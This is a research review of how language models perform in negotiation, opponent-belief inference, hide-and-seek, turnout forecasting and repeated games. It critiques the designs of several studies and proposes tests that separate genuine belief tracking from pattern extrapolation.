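*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports that models including GPT-4 tended to go along with unfair offers, and that rewording the prompt did little to fix this. Training may have made the models too agreeable. They also failed to use helpful information in their counter-offers, such as a negotiating partner's statement that it could give up all its firewood.

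Qwen's buyers moved against what they believed the seller wanted, while its sellers moved towards what they believed the buyer wanted. DeepSeek's agents accommodated the other side in both roles. General agreeableness doesn't explain the difference between Qwen's buyers and sellers, but Qwen may have learned from its training text that salespeople please customers and customers push back. Renaming the roles "party A" and "party B" while keeping the weights the same would test this.

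The prompt may also be a cause. It included instructions to "maximize YOUR outcome" and, for informed agents, to offer the other side just enough to accept. But it also stressed that making a deal was important, and later in the negotiation it repeated that any deal above the agent's limit was better than none. That limit was the value of the worst feasible contract, so almost any deal qualified. A seller that followed these instructions had little reason to hold out.

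An informed seller also didn't know the least the buyer would accept, which it needed to exploit the buyer. The list showed only what the buyer wanted. When Zhang and colleagues revealed facts about the other side to GPT-5 in single-price haggling, learning the other side's limit raised its earnings most. Researchers could test whether pressure to agree or the missing limit held the sellers back by giving both sides a real alternative to a deal and telling the informed side what the other's alternative was worth.

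### Inferring priorities from bids

*Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can infer a negotiator's priorities they haven't been told, using bids alone, without messages. Four scripted negotiators, all of which tended to concede over time, played one another in 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds, across five settings with 240 to 625 possible deals each. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 read one side's offers and estimated how much it cared about each issue and each option. The researchers used these estimates to rank every possible deal and compared the ranking with the true one.

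They also tested two counting rules. The simpler one adds $1-t$ to an issue's score whenever the negotiator keeps the same position on it from one offer to the next, where $t$ is the fraction of the available time used so far. Suppose a seller holds firm on delivery at times 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but on the warranty only at 0.1. Delivery scores 2.4 and the warranty 0.9, so the rule gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

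The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and true orders, where 1 is perfect, for five of the models and both rules:

| | Car | Fruit | Energy | Holiday | Island | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting rule | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| o4-mini | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Grok 3 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
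| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Counting rule using blocks of offers | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that the models outperform the counting rules in most settings. On average, though, the simple rule ranks deals better than any of the eight models. Its lead comes from the Island setting, and when that is excluded, o4-mini is slightly ahead, at 0.77 against 0.75. Some models judged the size of the differences in value more accurately than the simple rule did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average error was 0.17, compared with 0.24 for the rule.

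The prompt also included two assumptions for interpreting the bids, that early offers show what the opponent really wants and that issues whose terms change often matter less. The counting rules rest on the same assumptions. The models therefore showed that they could apply a given method to a list of offers, which is useful, but not that they would think of the method themselves or reason about the opponent more deeply.

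### Inferring priorities from talk

Messages can make the other side's priorities much easier to learn, because negotiators often say what they want. In an example from *The Price of Thought*, by Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, two players divide a book, two hats and two balls. One values each ball at 4 and the book at nothing, while the other values the book at 6 and each ball at 1. They tell each other their preferences and quickly agree on a division worth 9 points to one and 7 to the other.

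Most research on dialogue uses CaSiNo, a collection of conversations in which people acting as campsite neighbours divide food, water and firewood. Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, trained a small model to rank the speaker's priorities. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do the same without such training, and *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) did so with a 70-billion-parameter model. *Mind or Message?* (2026) instead tested language models negotiating over five issues.

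| | Top priority correct | By guessing | Full order correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues: GPT-4, whole dialogue | 79% | 33% | – | – |
| Chawla and colleagues: trained ranker, five messages | 83% | 33% | 64% | 17% |
| The same ranker, early messages weighted more | 70% | 33% | 49% | 17% |
| Prompted 70B model, early messages weighted more | 63% | 33% | 37% | 17% |
| *Mind or Message?*: five issues | 51% | 20% | – | – |

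On 100 of the campsite dialogues, a human expert got the full order of priorities right 75 per cent of the time and the trained ranker 66 per cent. The ranker was right 69 per cent of the time when the two people's priorities were similar, but only 60 per cent when they differed. Chawla and colleagues suggest that people with similar priorities, who are competing for the same things, state their preferences and make offers more often. If so, priorities are harder to infer in the negotiations where trading across issues would gain more.

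In *Mind or Message?*, the negotiating models were almost as confident when they were wrong about the opponent's top priority as when they were right, with average confidence of 0.520 and 0.537 respectively. Models that only read the transcript did about as well at understanding the opponent as those that had negotiated.

It is difficult to compare how accurately models infer preferences from dialogue and from bids, because the studies use rankings of different things. *Mind or Message?* reports a score of 0.49 on Kendall's measure of rank agreement for ordering five issues from dialogue. The eight models in the bidding study average between 0.51 and 0.59 on the same measure, but for ordering hundreds of deals. Showing a model only the bids, only the messages, or both from the same negotiations would show how much each contributes.

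### From better inference to better deals

Having a model estimate everyone's priorities doesn't necessarily improve the outcome. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) had six GPT-4.1 agents negotiate the building of a sports facility. Only 3 of 720 possible deals suited everyone, and all six agents agreed in 37 per cent of 500 runs. They agreed in 40 per cent when the leading agent also estimated the others' scores directly, and in 32 per cent when every agent did so. Either difference could be due to chance.

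Models can find good trades when people confide in them. In January 2026, Yang and Nyarko had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised contract, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it, as they did 87 per cent of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. GPT-4.1 had no stake in the deal, though, and the people had already settled the price, so they risked less by revealing what they wanted.

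Stronger models also do well when the prompt gives them most of what they need. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), models bargained over a quantity and a payment, with the payoff formulas in the prompt. The most capable models captured 98.9 per cent of the available profit before subtracting any cost of delay. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a Claude model reached a nearly efficient contract in only 21.2 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5 per cent, although the models reached agreements easily.

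A model that knows the other side's priorities still has to predict how that side will respond to an offer. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compares successive versions of a 4-billion-parameter model during training. It reports that better prediction of the other side's next action correlated with better deals, but more accurate inference of the other side's preferences hardly correlated with them. General improvement during training could explain the correlation with prediction, but it would probably have produced one with preference inference too.

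## Tests that separate inference from extrapolation

A bargaining partner's limit and priorities stay fixed, so researchers can write them down in advance and compare a model's beliefs with them. An opponent that learns is harder to use as a test, because researchers have to know what it believes in every round. In their October 2026 study of hide-and-seek, Xie and colleagues solve this problem by using programs as opponents, running recursive learners of orders 0, 1 and 2 in tomsup, a Python package for simulating theory of mind. Before each round, the program holds a probability that the model will go left and a probability that the program itself will go left. The researchers can score a model's forecasts and stated beliefs against these exact figures, whereas Sohail and colleagues fit behavioural models to players' choices.

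Xie and colleagues test models in three settings. In live play, each combination of model, role and opponent gets 20 matches of 50 rounds. The model's moves affect what the opponent learns, so two models soon face different logs. With fixed histories, every model reads the same recorded logs, most of them ten rounds long, and its answer has no effect on the next round. Nearly all the forecast and belief errors are measured on these short logs, not in the 50-round matches. In the third setting, the researchers give the model information that a player would normally have to infer, such as the opponent's type, its exact updating rules or its current belief, and measure what improves.

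### What a live score can hide

In one role, Qwen2.5-72B (2024) scored 48 out of 50 in each of its 20 matches against win-stay/lose-shift. But beating that opponent takes little insight. It switches sides whenever it loses, so once it is losing every round it alternates between left and right, and the model only has to continue the pattern.

Against the order-2 learner, the same model lost 13.0 points a match as seeker and 16.1 as hider. The much smaller 3-billion-parameter version lost 4.9 and 11.1. A player who tossed a coin every round would average zero against any opponent, so the learner must have exploited regularities in both models' moves.

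### GPT-5.4 with and without the opponent's belief

The most direct test of belief tracking used 24 fixed histories. GPT-5.4 (2026) was given the log of each one, without a description of the opponent, and was asked what the opponent believed and what it would do next. Its estimates of the opponent's beliefs had a mean squared error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 from always answering 0.5. Asking about beliefs didn't clearly improve its forecasts of the opponent's moves. Their error was 0.059 with the extra question and 0.064 without it, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

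The opponents' beliefs were typically about 0.11 away from 0.5, while GPT-5.4's estimates typically missed them by about 0.16, so GPT-5.4 did worse than a constant guess of 0.5. Its estimates were poor, but they could still have contained some information. For example, if the true belief is 0.6 and the model answers 0.8, it has the direction right but still scores worse than the constant guess.

The logs contained enough information for better forecasts. A predictor trained on other matches reached a forecast error of 0.019 on the same logs. The predictor had an advantage, because it had already learned how these opponents behave, while GPT-5.4 had to work it out from at most nine rounds.

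GPT-5.4 could apply the opponent's updating rules accurately, but it couldn't reliably infer the opponent's beliefs from the log alone. When the prompt gave the exact rules and the opponent's starting state, the model carried its own results forward from round to round and calculated the opponent's move probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases.

Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 its own earlier estimate of the opponent's belief, the true value, or a value from another match, on 54 decisions from six matches. The model chose the best action 66.7 per cent of the time with its own estimate and 96.3 per cent of the time with the true belief. The true belief also reduced its forecast error from 0.043 to 0.015, and lowered expected regret, the average payoff lost by not choosing the best action, by 0.19 points a round (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.27).

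The true belief beat a belief taken from an unrelated match by 0.30 points (0.20 to 0.39), a larger margin than it had over GPT-5.4's own estimates. Those estimates were therefore about 0.11 points better than the unrelated belief, which suggests that they contained some useful information. Six matches are too few to rely much on that figure.

To use the supplied belief, a model only has to go where the opponent doesn't expect it. This rule works for hiders because seekers go where they expect the hider, and for seekers because hiders avoid the place where they expect the seeker. The jump to 96.3 per cent shows that GPT-5.4 can turn a belief into a move, but it could have done so without recursive reasoning. The rule may also explain why the belief helped so much more here than the supplied posterior helped Claude Opus 4.7 in price bargaining, where no such rule turns a belief into the best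 offer.

### What training changed in Qwen2.5-7B

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B (2024), first on moves and then on probabilities. The move training used 9,600 decisions from past matches, each labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Before this training, the model lost 13.5 points a match to the order-2 learner as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards, it gained 2.3 as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider.

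These are large gains, but both final scores are close to zero, the expected score for choosing by coin flip. The model could have achieved most of the improvement by becoming less predictable, without learning to predict its opponent. Against a new opponent, GPT-5.4, it earned 1.9 points a match as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider. A second version, which Xie and colleagues also trained to name the opponent's strategy and next move, improved in live play too, but its reports of the opponent's belief were still less accurate than a constant guess (an error of 0.016 against 0.011).

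Training on probabilities affected forecasts more clearly. The researchers gave Qwen the log and a description of the opponent, and trained it on the opponent's true probability of each move in 240 ten-round matches. The description included the opponent's type, settings and initial internal state. It left out the opponent's current belief and updating rules. On new matches, the forecast error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, far below the constant forecast's error of 0.059.

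Removing the description undid most of this. The researchers then continued the training in two ways, once with the description in every example and once with it in only half of them:

| Qwen2.5-7B's training | Forecast error with description | Forecast error from the log alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability training | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Continued, description always included | 0.009 | 0.049 |
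| Continued, description left out half the time | 0.009 | 0.034 |

Part of the rise from 0.012 to 0.052 is unavoidable, because even a perfect reasoner would forecast less accurately if it had to infer the opponent's type from a few moves. The last row shows that at least a third of the error could be avoided, since the model reached 0.034 from the same logs. To find out how much of the rest is avoidable, the researchers would need to calculate the best possible forecast from each log by averaging over the opponent types, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

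Forecasts improved for learners of orders 1 and 2 but got worse for order 0, the simplest. If the model had learned to tell the types apart, its forecasts should have improved, or at least held steady, for all three. Instead, they seem to have shifted towards what higher-order opponents typically do. Even for order 2, the improved forecasts weren't clearly better than a constant forecast.

Another reason for caution is that the original probability-trained model lost much of its advantage in the later rounds of longer matches. With the description included, its error over 30-round matches was 0.022, compared with 0.050 for a forecast based on the frequency of past moves. Over rounds 11 to 30, the errors were 0.028 and 0.034. Frequency forecasts improve as moves accumulate, and the model had trained only on ten-round matches.

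The reinforcement-learning runs show that a model's answers can be consistent with each other even when its forecasts are inaccurate. In one run, Xie and colleagues rewarded Qwen for accurate probabilities and for making each part of its answer follow from the one before. After 120 updates, each step from forecast to predicted move to best reply to final action was consistent more than 99 per cent of the time. But the forecasts had an error of 0.117, compared with 0.078 for forecasting the same probability every time. They also tended to be high when the true probability was low.

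### Forecasting turnout from reordered prices

Another way to catch a model following patterns is to rearrange its history without changing what it should conclude. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tried this in September 2026 with 50 copies of GPT-5 (2025). In each round, the agents see a price $p$, forecast how many of them will join a public project, and decide whether to join. An agent that joins earns

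$$u_i = \theta_i + \beta N - p$$

where $N$ is the number who join and $\theta_i$ is the agent's private value for the project, a different whole number from 0 to 49 for each agent. An agent that stays out earns nothing. The setting $\beta$ determines how much each participant adds to everyone else's payoff, and is either 0.25 (weak interdependence) or 0.75 (strong).

If everyone expects a turnout of $N^e$, the agents who join are those with a value of at least $p - \beta N^e$, or about $50 - p + \beta N^e$ of them. In a rational expectations equilibrium, the turnout everyone expects is the one that occurs:

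$$N^* = \frac{50-p}{1-\beta}$$

For example, 30 agents should join when the price is 27.49 and interdependence is weak. The agent with the lowest value among them, 20, earns 20 + 7.5 − 27.49 = 0.01.

Past prices don't appear in the formula, so an agent that works out the equilibrium should make the same forecast at 27.49 whether prices have been rising, falling or jumping. An agent that extends a trend should forecast well when prices move steadily and badly when they jump.

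Liu and colleagues used the same six prices in four orders. Two were steady, one rising and one falling. The converging order starts at the two extremes and works inwards (49.99, 12.49, 42.49, 19.99, 34.99, 27.49 with weak interdependence), and the diverging order is the same list backwards. They also varied how many past rounds the agents could see. The table gives the typical distance between forecast and equilibrium, in agents:

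| Price order | Weak: shortest history | Weak: 3 rounds | Weak: 6 rounds | Strong: shortest history | Strong: 3 rounds | Strong: 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Converging | 15.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| Diverging | 17.2 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

In a separate static condition with no history at all, the error was 6.7 with weak interdependence and 14.0 with strong.

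The paper labels the shortest history as zero rounds, but in the procedure it describes, the program announces the previous round's turnout every round. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report of the same data, describes the shortest history as the most recent round. The static condition is therefore the only safe no-history baseline.

### Does the benefit vanish without a trend?

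Liu and colleagues conclude that a longer history largely stops helping when prices jump, and that performance falls back to its level without any history. Their results for the converging order fit this well. With weak interdependence, the error falls from 15.9 to 6.5, about the same as the static 6.7. With strong interdependence, it ends at 13.9, compared with the static 14.0.

The lack of a trend can't explain why agents learned from the diverging order and not the converging one. The diverging order is the converging order in reverse, so its jumps are the same sizes and it has no more of a trend. Yet with the diverging order, the error falls to 3.3 under weak interdependence, half the static error, and to 8.8 under strong interdependence, well below 14.0.

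A difficult first round cannot explain the higher error in the converging order, because the falling order also opens at the highest price, and its error with three rounds of history was only 2.1. Fitting a line through past prices and turnouts would predict a lower error in the converging order than in the diverging order. After two rounds of the converging order, the agents have seen the highest and lowest prices and only need to estimate turnout at prices in between, whereas in the diverging order every new price lies outside the range they have seen.

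Chance could explain the difference. The 7,800 forecasts amount to one six-round session for each of the 26 conditions. The 50 agents in a session share the same public history, so they aren't 50 independent tests, and one odd turnout early on can mislead all of them. However, Qwen3-Plus shows a similar difference with weak interdependence. Its error with the longest history was 14.4 in the converging order and 10.6 in the diverging order, compared with 13.3 with no history. With strong interdependence, the two orders gave nearly the same error.

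The table's best evidence of pattern-following comes from the shortest history. When prices jumped and interdependence was weak, agents who saw only the latest round had errors of 15.9 and 17.2, more than twice the error with no history. They seem to have shifted their forecasts towards the last turnout even though the price had changed completely.

There are also signs of reasoning in the static condition. Liu and colleagues rescale prices so that the equilibrium turnout falls by 10 agents for each step up in price. GPT-5's forecasts fell by 8.3 with weak interdependence and 3.9 with strong. Suppose an agent starts by expecting half the group to join, works out who would join if everyone expected that, and repeats this $k$ times. Its forecasts would fall by

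$$10\,(1-\beta^k)$$

per step. One round of reasoning gives 7.5 and 2.5, and two give 9.4 and 4.4. GPT-5 is between one and two rounds in both cases. Other mixtures of reasoning and guessing could produce the same averages, but the flat forecasts that Liu and colleagues treat as a failure of recursive reasoning are about what shallow recursive reasoning would produce. It would also explain why the errors are larger with strong interdependence, since each round of reasoning removes three-quarters of the remaining error when $\beta$ is 0.25 but only a quarter of it when $\beta$ is 0.75.

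### When using history is the rational choice

A more basic problem with the benchmark is that the equilibrium is the right forecast only if the other agents play it, and GPT-5's copies didn't. Measuring error from the equilibrium therefore penalises accurate forecasts of the others, most heavily where interdependence is strongest. Suppose the price is 42.49 and interdependence is strong, so that 30 agents join in equilibrium. If the others expect only 20 to join, then 22 will. An agent that has learned this from earlier rounds and forecasts 22 is right, but Liu and colleagues' measure gives it an error of 8. In the same situation with weak interdependence, 27 agents join, and a correct forecast gets an error of only 3.

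In this kind of game, one person's action makes the same action more attractive to everyone else, so rational players gain by partly copying irrational ones (Fehr and Tyran, 2005, *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*). Naive players therefore have a disproportionate effect on the outcome (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989, *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*).

People are also slow to move away from past play in these tests. Fehr and Tyran describe an experiment in which groups of four players set prices, and each player did best by raising or lowering their price along with the others. Halfway through, the experimenters announced a change that cut the equilibrium price from 18 to 6. Players could read the best reply to any expected average price from a table, but when the table showed payoffs in nominal terms, prices fell very slowly. A player who expected the others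 to adjust slowly did best by adjusting slowly too.

Liu and colleagues' results therefore show that GPT-5 didn't play the equilibrium and that its forecasts depended on what it had seen. They don't show whether it was extending a pattern or forming a sensible belief about 49 other agents who weren't playing the equilibrium either. Comparing each forecast with the actual turnout would help distinguish the two, but the published errors measure only the distance from equilibrium.

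Replacing the other 49 agents with programs that follow a fixed rule would be better still. The order of past rounds would then carry no information about the rule, if the model saw the same rounds in each order. In the existing design, the model sees different rounds before it reaches a given price. The price of 27.49 comes last in the converging order, after five rounds, and first in the diverging order, after none. A cleaner version would show the same five pairs of price and turnout in different orders and then ask for a forecast at the same sixth price. Any consistent difference between the forecasts would be due to the order.

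It would also help to separate the effect of price order from that of interdependence. In a smaller study with six agents, *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that random price orders kept Qwen-turbo's forecasts from settling at the equilibrium. But with strong interdependence, the forecasts stayed too high even when the price was the same in every round and there was no trend to disrupt.

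### What a decisive test needs

Xie and colleagues set out two requirements for future tests. First, simple cues, such as how often the opponent makes each move and how often the player wins, should be equal across the cases being compared. Second, the opponents should be chosen so that a player that tracks beliefs and a player that merely reacts will act differently after some telling feedback. An unconditional cooperator and a GRIM player meet the first requirement until someone defects, and the next few moves can then meet the second.

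Hide-and-seek logs can satisfy both requirements. In the two below, the model is the seeker, and the hider makes the same moves in each:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hider, both logs | L | R | R | L | R | L | L | R |
| Seeker, log A | L | L | L | R | L | L | L | R |
| Seeker, log B | R | R | L | R | R | R | L | R |

In both logs, the hider has gone left four times and right four times, so counting its moves gives an even forecast. The seeker has won four of the eight rounds, and half the times it looked in each place. The last two rounds are also the same in both logs. The seeker won the final round by looking right, so win-stay/lose-shift chooses right again.

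The two logs differ only in the seeker's own habits. It went left six times in log A and twice in log B. The model is then told that the hider tracks where the seeker usually looks and avoids that place. After log A, the hider expects the seeker to go left and will tend to hide on the right, while after log B it will tend to hide on the left. A seeker that works out the hider's belief should therefore go right after log A and left after log B.

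A seeker that evens out its own choices would make the same two moves without using any information about the hider. To rule this out, the researcher can keep the same logs but describe a hider that wants to be found and so hides where it expects the seeker to look. This reverses the correct answers, but the evening-out rule still gives right and then left. A model that gets all four cases right has combined the hider's likely belief with its goal. To test whether the model can also infer the goal, the researcher can replace the description with earlier rounds that reveal it, while keeping the simple counts equal.

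In a human experiment close to this design, Devaine and colleagues had 26 people play 60-round games against a biased random sequence and recursive learners of orders 0, 1 and 2. One version was presented as hide-and-seek against other players, with the participant as seeker, and the other as a choice between two slot machines. The algorithms and feedback were the same in both. People finished 1.8 points ahead on average in hide-and-seek and 1.3 points behind at the slot machines, and the gap was largest against the order-1 learner. Everyone played hide-and-seek first, so tiredness might have contributed, but people did equally well in both versions against the biased random sequence, where thinking about an opponent's beliefs offers no advantage.

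Researchers could easily try the same change of story on a language model. If the model makes the same forecasts from a given log whether it is told that a slot machine or a hider produced it, the model is probably not using the idea that the hider has beliefs. If the forecasts differ, the researcher still has to check that they differ in the right direction, since models can respond to the wording alone. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that the main threats to such measurements in 1,855 games were invalid replies and the way the prompt framed the game.

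Tests that supply a belief should also check whether the model does better with the true belief than with a wrong one, because a change in its action isn't enough to show that it uses the belief correctly. In one fixed-history experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted either the true belief or one from another match into the answers of a version of Qwen that they had trained by reinforcement learning. The swap changed the model's final action in 10.3 per cent of 600 decisions, so the model was responding to the inserted belief. But its forecasts weren't clearly more accurate with the true belief than with the wrong one.

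Finally, the forecasts have to stay accurate in live play. Xie and colleagues have not yet tested this with the Qwen models they trained on probabilities. The training logs came from players whose moves followed a pattern fixed in advance, whatever the opponent did. In a live match, the model's forecasts would affect its moves and therefore the evidence it sees next. It could also seek evidence, for example by choosing left several times in a row to see whether the hider starts to avoid left.

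## What models fitted to choices say about strategy

The hide-and-seek tests check a model's reported forecasts against the opponent's known beliefs, but most records of repeated games contain only moves. Researchers fit several learning rules to these moves and compare how well each predicts choices left out of the fitting, to work out which rule the player might have followed. They then simulate play using the best-predicting rule and check whether it resembles the player's behavior.

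In August 2026, Sohail and colleagues applied this method to 2,099 runs of language models and 251 people. In the inspection game, 67 people and four models played 150 rounds as the employee. The models, tested in 2025, were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. The employer was an algorithm that tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for how its own moves affected the employee's expectations.

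### Three learning rules

The employee earns 50 points for working when the employer inspects or for shirking when it doesn't, and nothing otherwise. The simplest rule is reward learning, which ignores the employer. The player keeps a value $V$ for each option and moves the value of the option it chose towards the reward $r_t$ it received:

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + \eta\,[\,r_t - V_t(a)\,]$$

A player using fictitious play instead tracks $q_t$, the probability that the employer won't inspect. Here $y_t$ is 1 if the employer didn't inspect in round $t$ and 0 if it did:

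$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(y_t - q_t)$$

With a fixed learning rate $\eta$, the weight of each past move is multiplied by $1-\eta$ every round. Over a long game, this is the weighted count of past moves described earlier, with $\gamma = 1-\eta$.

The third rule, influence learning, adds a second-order belief. The player assumes that the employer also learns from the employee's moves:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(y_t - q_t) + \kappa\,(x_t - Q_t), \qquad Q_t = \frac15 - \frac{1}{5\beta}\log\frac{1-q_t}{q_t}$$

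Here $x_t$ is 1 if the employee worked, and $Q_t$ is the probability of work that the employer must expect if its chance of not inspecting is $q_t$. If the employee works more than the employer expected, the employer should inspect less, so $q$ rises. At $\kappa = 0$ the rule becomes fictitious play. Under both belief rules, the employee is likely to work when $q$ is below one half and to shirk when it is above, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the choice depends on $q$.

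Suppose $q$ is 0.5, $\eta$ is 0.3, $\kappa$ is 0.1, and the employer doesn't inspect. Fictitious play raises $q$ to 0.65 whether the employee worked or shirked. Influence learning differs only in that its update also depends on the employee's own last move, so it raises $q$ to 0.73 if the employee worked and to 0.63 if it shirked.

Reward learning and fictitious play are also hard to tell apart in this game. Both make the player more likely to work after an inspection and more likely to shirk after a round without one. They differ only in the size of the change, so researchers need many rounds to distinguish them.

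### Which rule fits which player

Sohail and colleagues scored each rule by estimating how well it would predict a choice it hadn't been fitted to. The comparison included a player who works at a fixed rate and never learns. They then simulated the winning rule and checked whether its work rate, switching rate and payoff came within 0.05 of the observed values, on a scale from 0 to 1. In some runs, marked "prediction first", the model was prompted to predict the employer's next move before choosing its own.

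| Player | Points per round | Rounds worked | Best-predicting rule | What the simulated rule reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 34% | influence learning | all three |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 34% | influence learning | work rate and payoff |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 5% | reward learning | none |
| GPT-4.1, prediction first | 27.8 | 47% | influence learning | all three |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 1% | reward learning | none |
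| DeepSeek, prediction first | 25.1 | 40% | fictitious play | switching and payoff |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | – | none beat the fixed rate | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prediction first | 22.4 | 23% | influence learning | work rate and payoff |

DeepSeek's results show why the simulation is necessary. Reward learning predicted DeepSeek's choices best, but in simulation the fitted rule chose work in 66 per cent of rounds, while DeepSeek chose it in 1 per cent. In the prediction test, each prediction uses DeepSeek's real history, and a long run of shirking makes more shirking easy to predict. In the simulation, the rule's choices depend on its own earlier choices, and its behaviour drifts away from DeepSeek's.

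Influence learning fitted people's choices slightly better than the fixed rate did, by 60.0 units of log-likelihood (standard error 25.6) over about 10,000 choices. The typical probability it gave to the choice a person made was about 0.544, compared with 0.541 for the fixed rate. For GPT-5, the probabilities were about 0.57 and 0.53. Influence learning therefore describes GPT-5 better than it describes people, although when simulated it switched in 43 per cent of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53 per cent.

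A habit of alternating could also be mistaken for influence learning. The second-order term makes a player more likely to switch between working and shirking from one round to the next. A player who dislikes repeating a move would do the same without considering the employer. GPT-4.1 with the prediction prompt switched in 70 per cent of rounds, compared with about 50 per cent expected from random choice at its own work rate. Influence learning reproduced the 70 per cent figure, but a bias towards switching could too. Adding such a bias to fictitious play and refitting it would show how much of the second-order effect remains.

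Fifty copies of a model provide much less independent evidence than fifty people, because most of the models ran at temperature zero and the fitted settings hardly varied between copies of the same model. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of variation makes it hard to link the fitted settings to behaviour in the models. People with a higher $\kappa$, however, did switch more and earn more.

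### Asking for a prediction first

Social chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to predict the other player's choice before making its own. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Playing repeated games with large language models* for the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which GPT-4 (2023) did badly. Two players earn nothing unless they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. GPT-4 earned 10 points when both chose its favourite and 7 when both chose the other. Its partner was a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do.

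GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round, which earns an average of 5 points a round. Alternating with its partner would have earned 8.5. Yet when asked, it correctly predicted the partner's next move from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it only watched the game. In the 2023 preprint of the same study, GPT-4 started alternating from round 6 when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's move before each choice. This prompt also helped it coordinate with human partners.

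GPT-4 could make the prediction all along, but the prediction affected its choice only when the prompt connected the two. Even such a prompt can fail to make a model act on its predictions. In *Position* (2024), a critique of theory-of-mind benchmarks, Mistral Large 2 (2024) played partners that always made the same move. With a similar prompt, it predicted 95 per cent of their moves in the Battle of the Sexes but scored about 1.7 points a round less than the best possible play.

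In the inspection game, the prompt raised the payoffs of all three models that received it by 7 to 9 points a round. Sohail and colleagues attribute this to more sophisticated reasoning about the employer. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse than chance.

A simpler explanation for the gains is that the prompt broke a habit of shirking. Without the prompt, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 almost always shirked, so the employer learned to inspect, and the two models earned about 18 points a round. A player who chose by tossing a coin would earn 25 against any employer. With the prompt, DeepSeek earned 25.1 and Gemini still earned less than 25. Only GPT-4.1's result, 27.8, requires any success at predicting the employer.

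The prompt also affects which learning rule fits best. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes social chain-of-thought as a two-stage procedure in which the model predicts and then acts on the prediction, as in fictitious play. The change in DeepSeek's best-fitting rule from reward learning to fictitious play therefore shows that the model followed the prompt's instructions, but not that it would reason about an opponent without them.

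### Depth of reasoning in rock-paper-scissors

Sohail and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors to test whether players adjust to opponents with different depths of reasoning. People played a block of rounds against each of three bots, at levels 0, 1 and 2, while each run of a language model faced only one bot. The models fitted to the players' choices included reward learning, fictitious play and two versions of experience-weighted attraction. Experience-weighted attraction combines the first two, with a setting for how much a player also learns from the payoffs that unchosen moves would have earned.

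Two more candidate models involve recursive reasoning. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) developed the first, CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), to model people. A CHASE player first tracks which moves each side has favoured lately. It then works out what an opponent at each level of reasoning would do, compares this with what the opponent did, and updates the probability of each level by Bayes' rule. Finally, it responds to its average prediction across the levels. A ToMk player also reasons through several levels but updates its confidence in them with a simpler rule.

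GPT-5 scored higher than people and DeepSeek against every bot. Its score rose by 0.057 points a round for each extra level of bot depth, while people's scores fell by 0.032 and DeepSeek's by 0.233. Social chain-of-thought halved DeepSeek's decline to 0.116 but didn't clearly change its overall score.

The best-fitting rules don't correspond to these scores. CHASE fitted people and DeepSeek best, ToMk fitted GPT-5 best, and fictitious play fitted DeepSeek best when it had the prediction prompt. DeepSeek did better against deep opponents with that prompt, even though its best-fitting rule was then the shallower one. Before the penalty for extra parameters, CHASE fitted the choices best in every group, though for GPT-5 its fit was indistinguishable from ToMk's.

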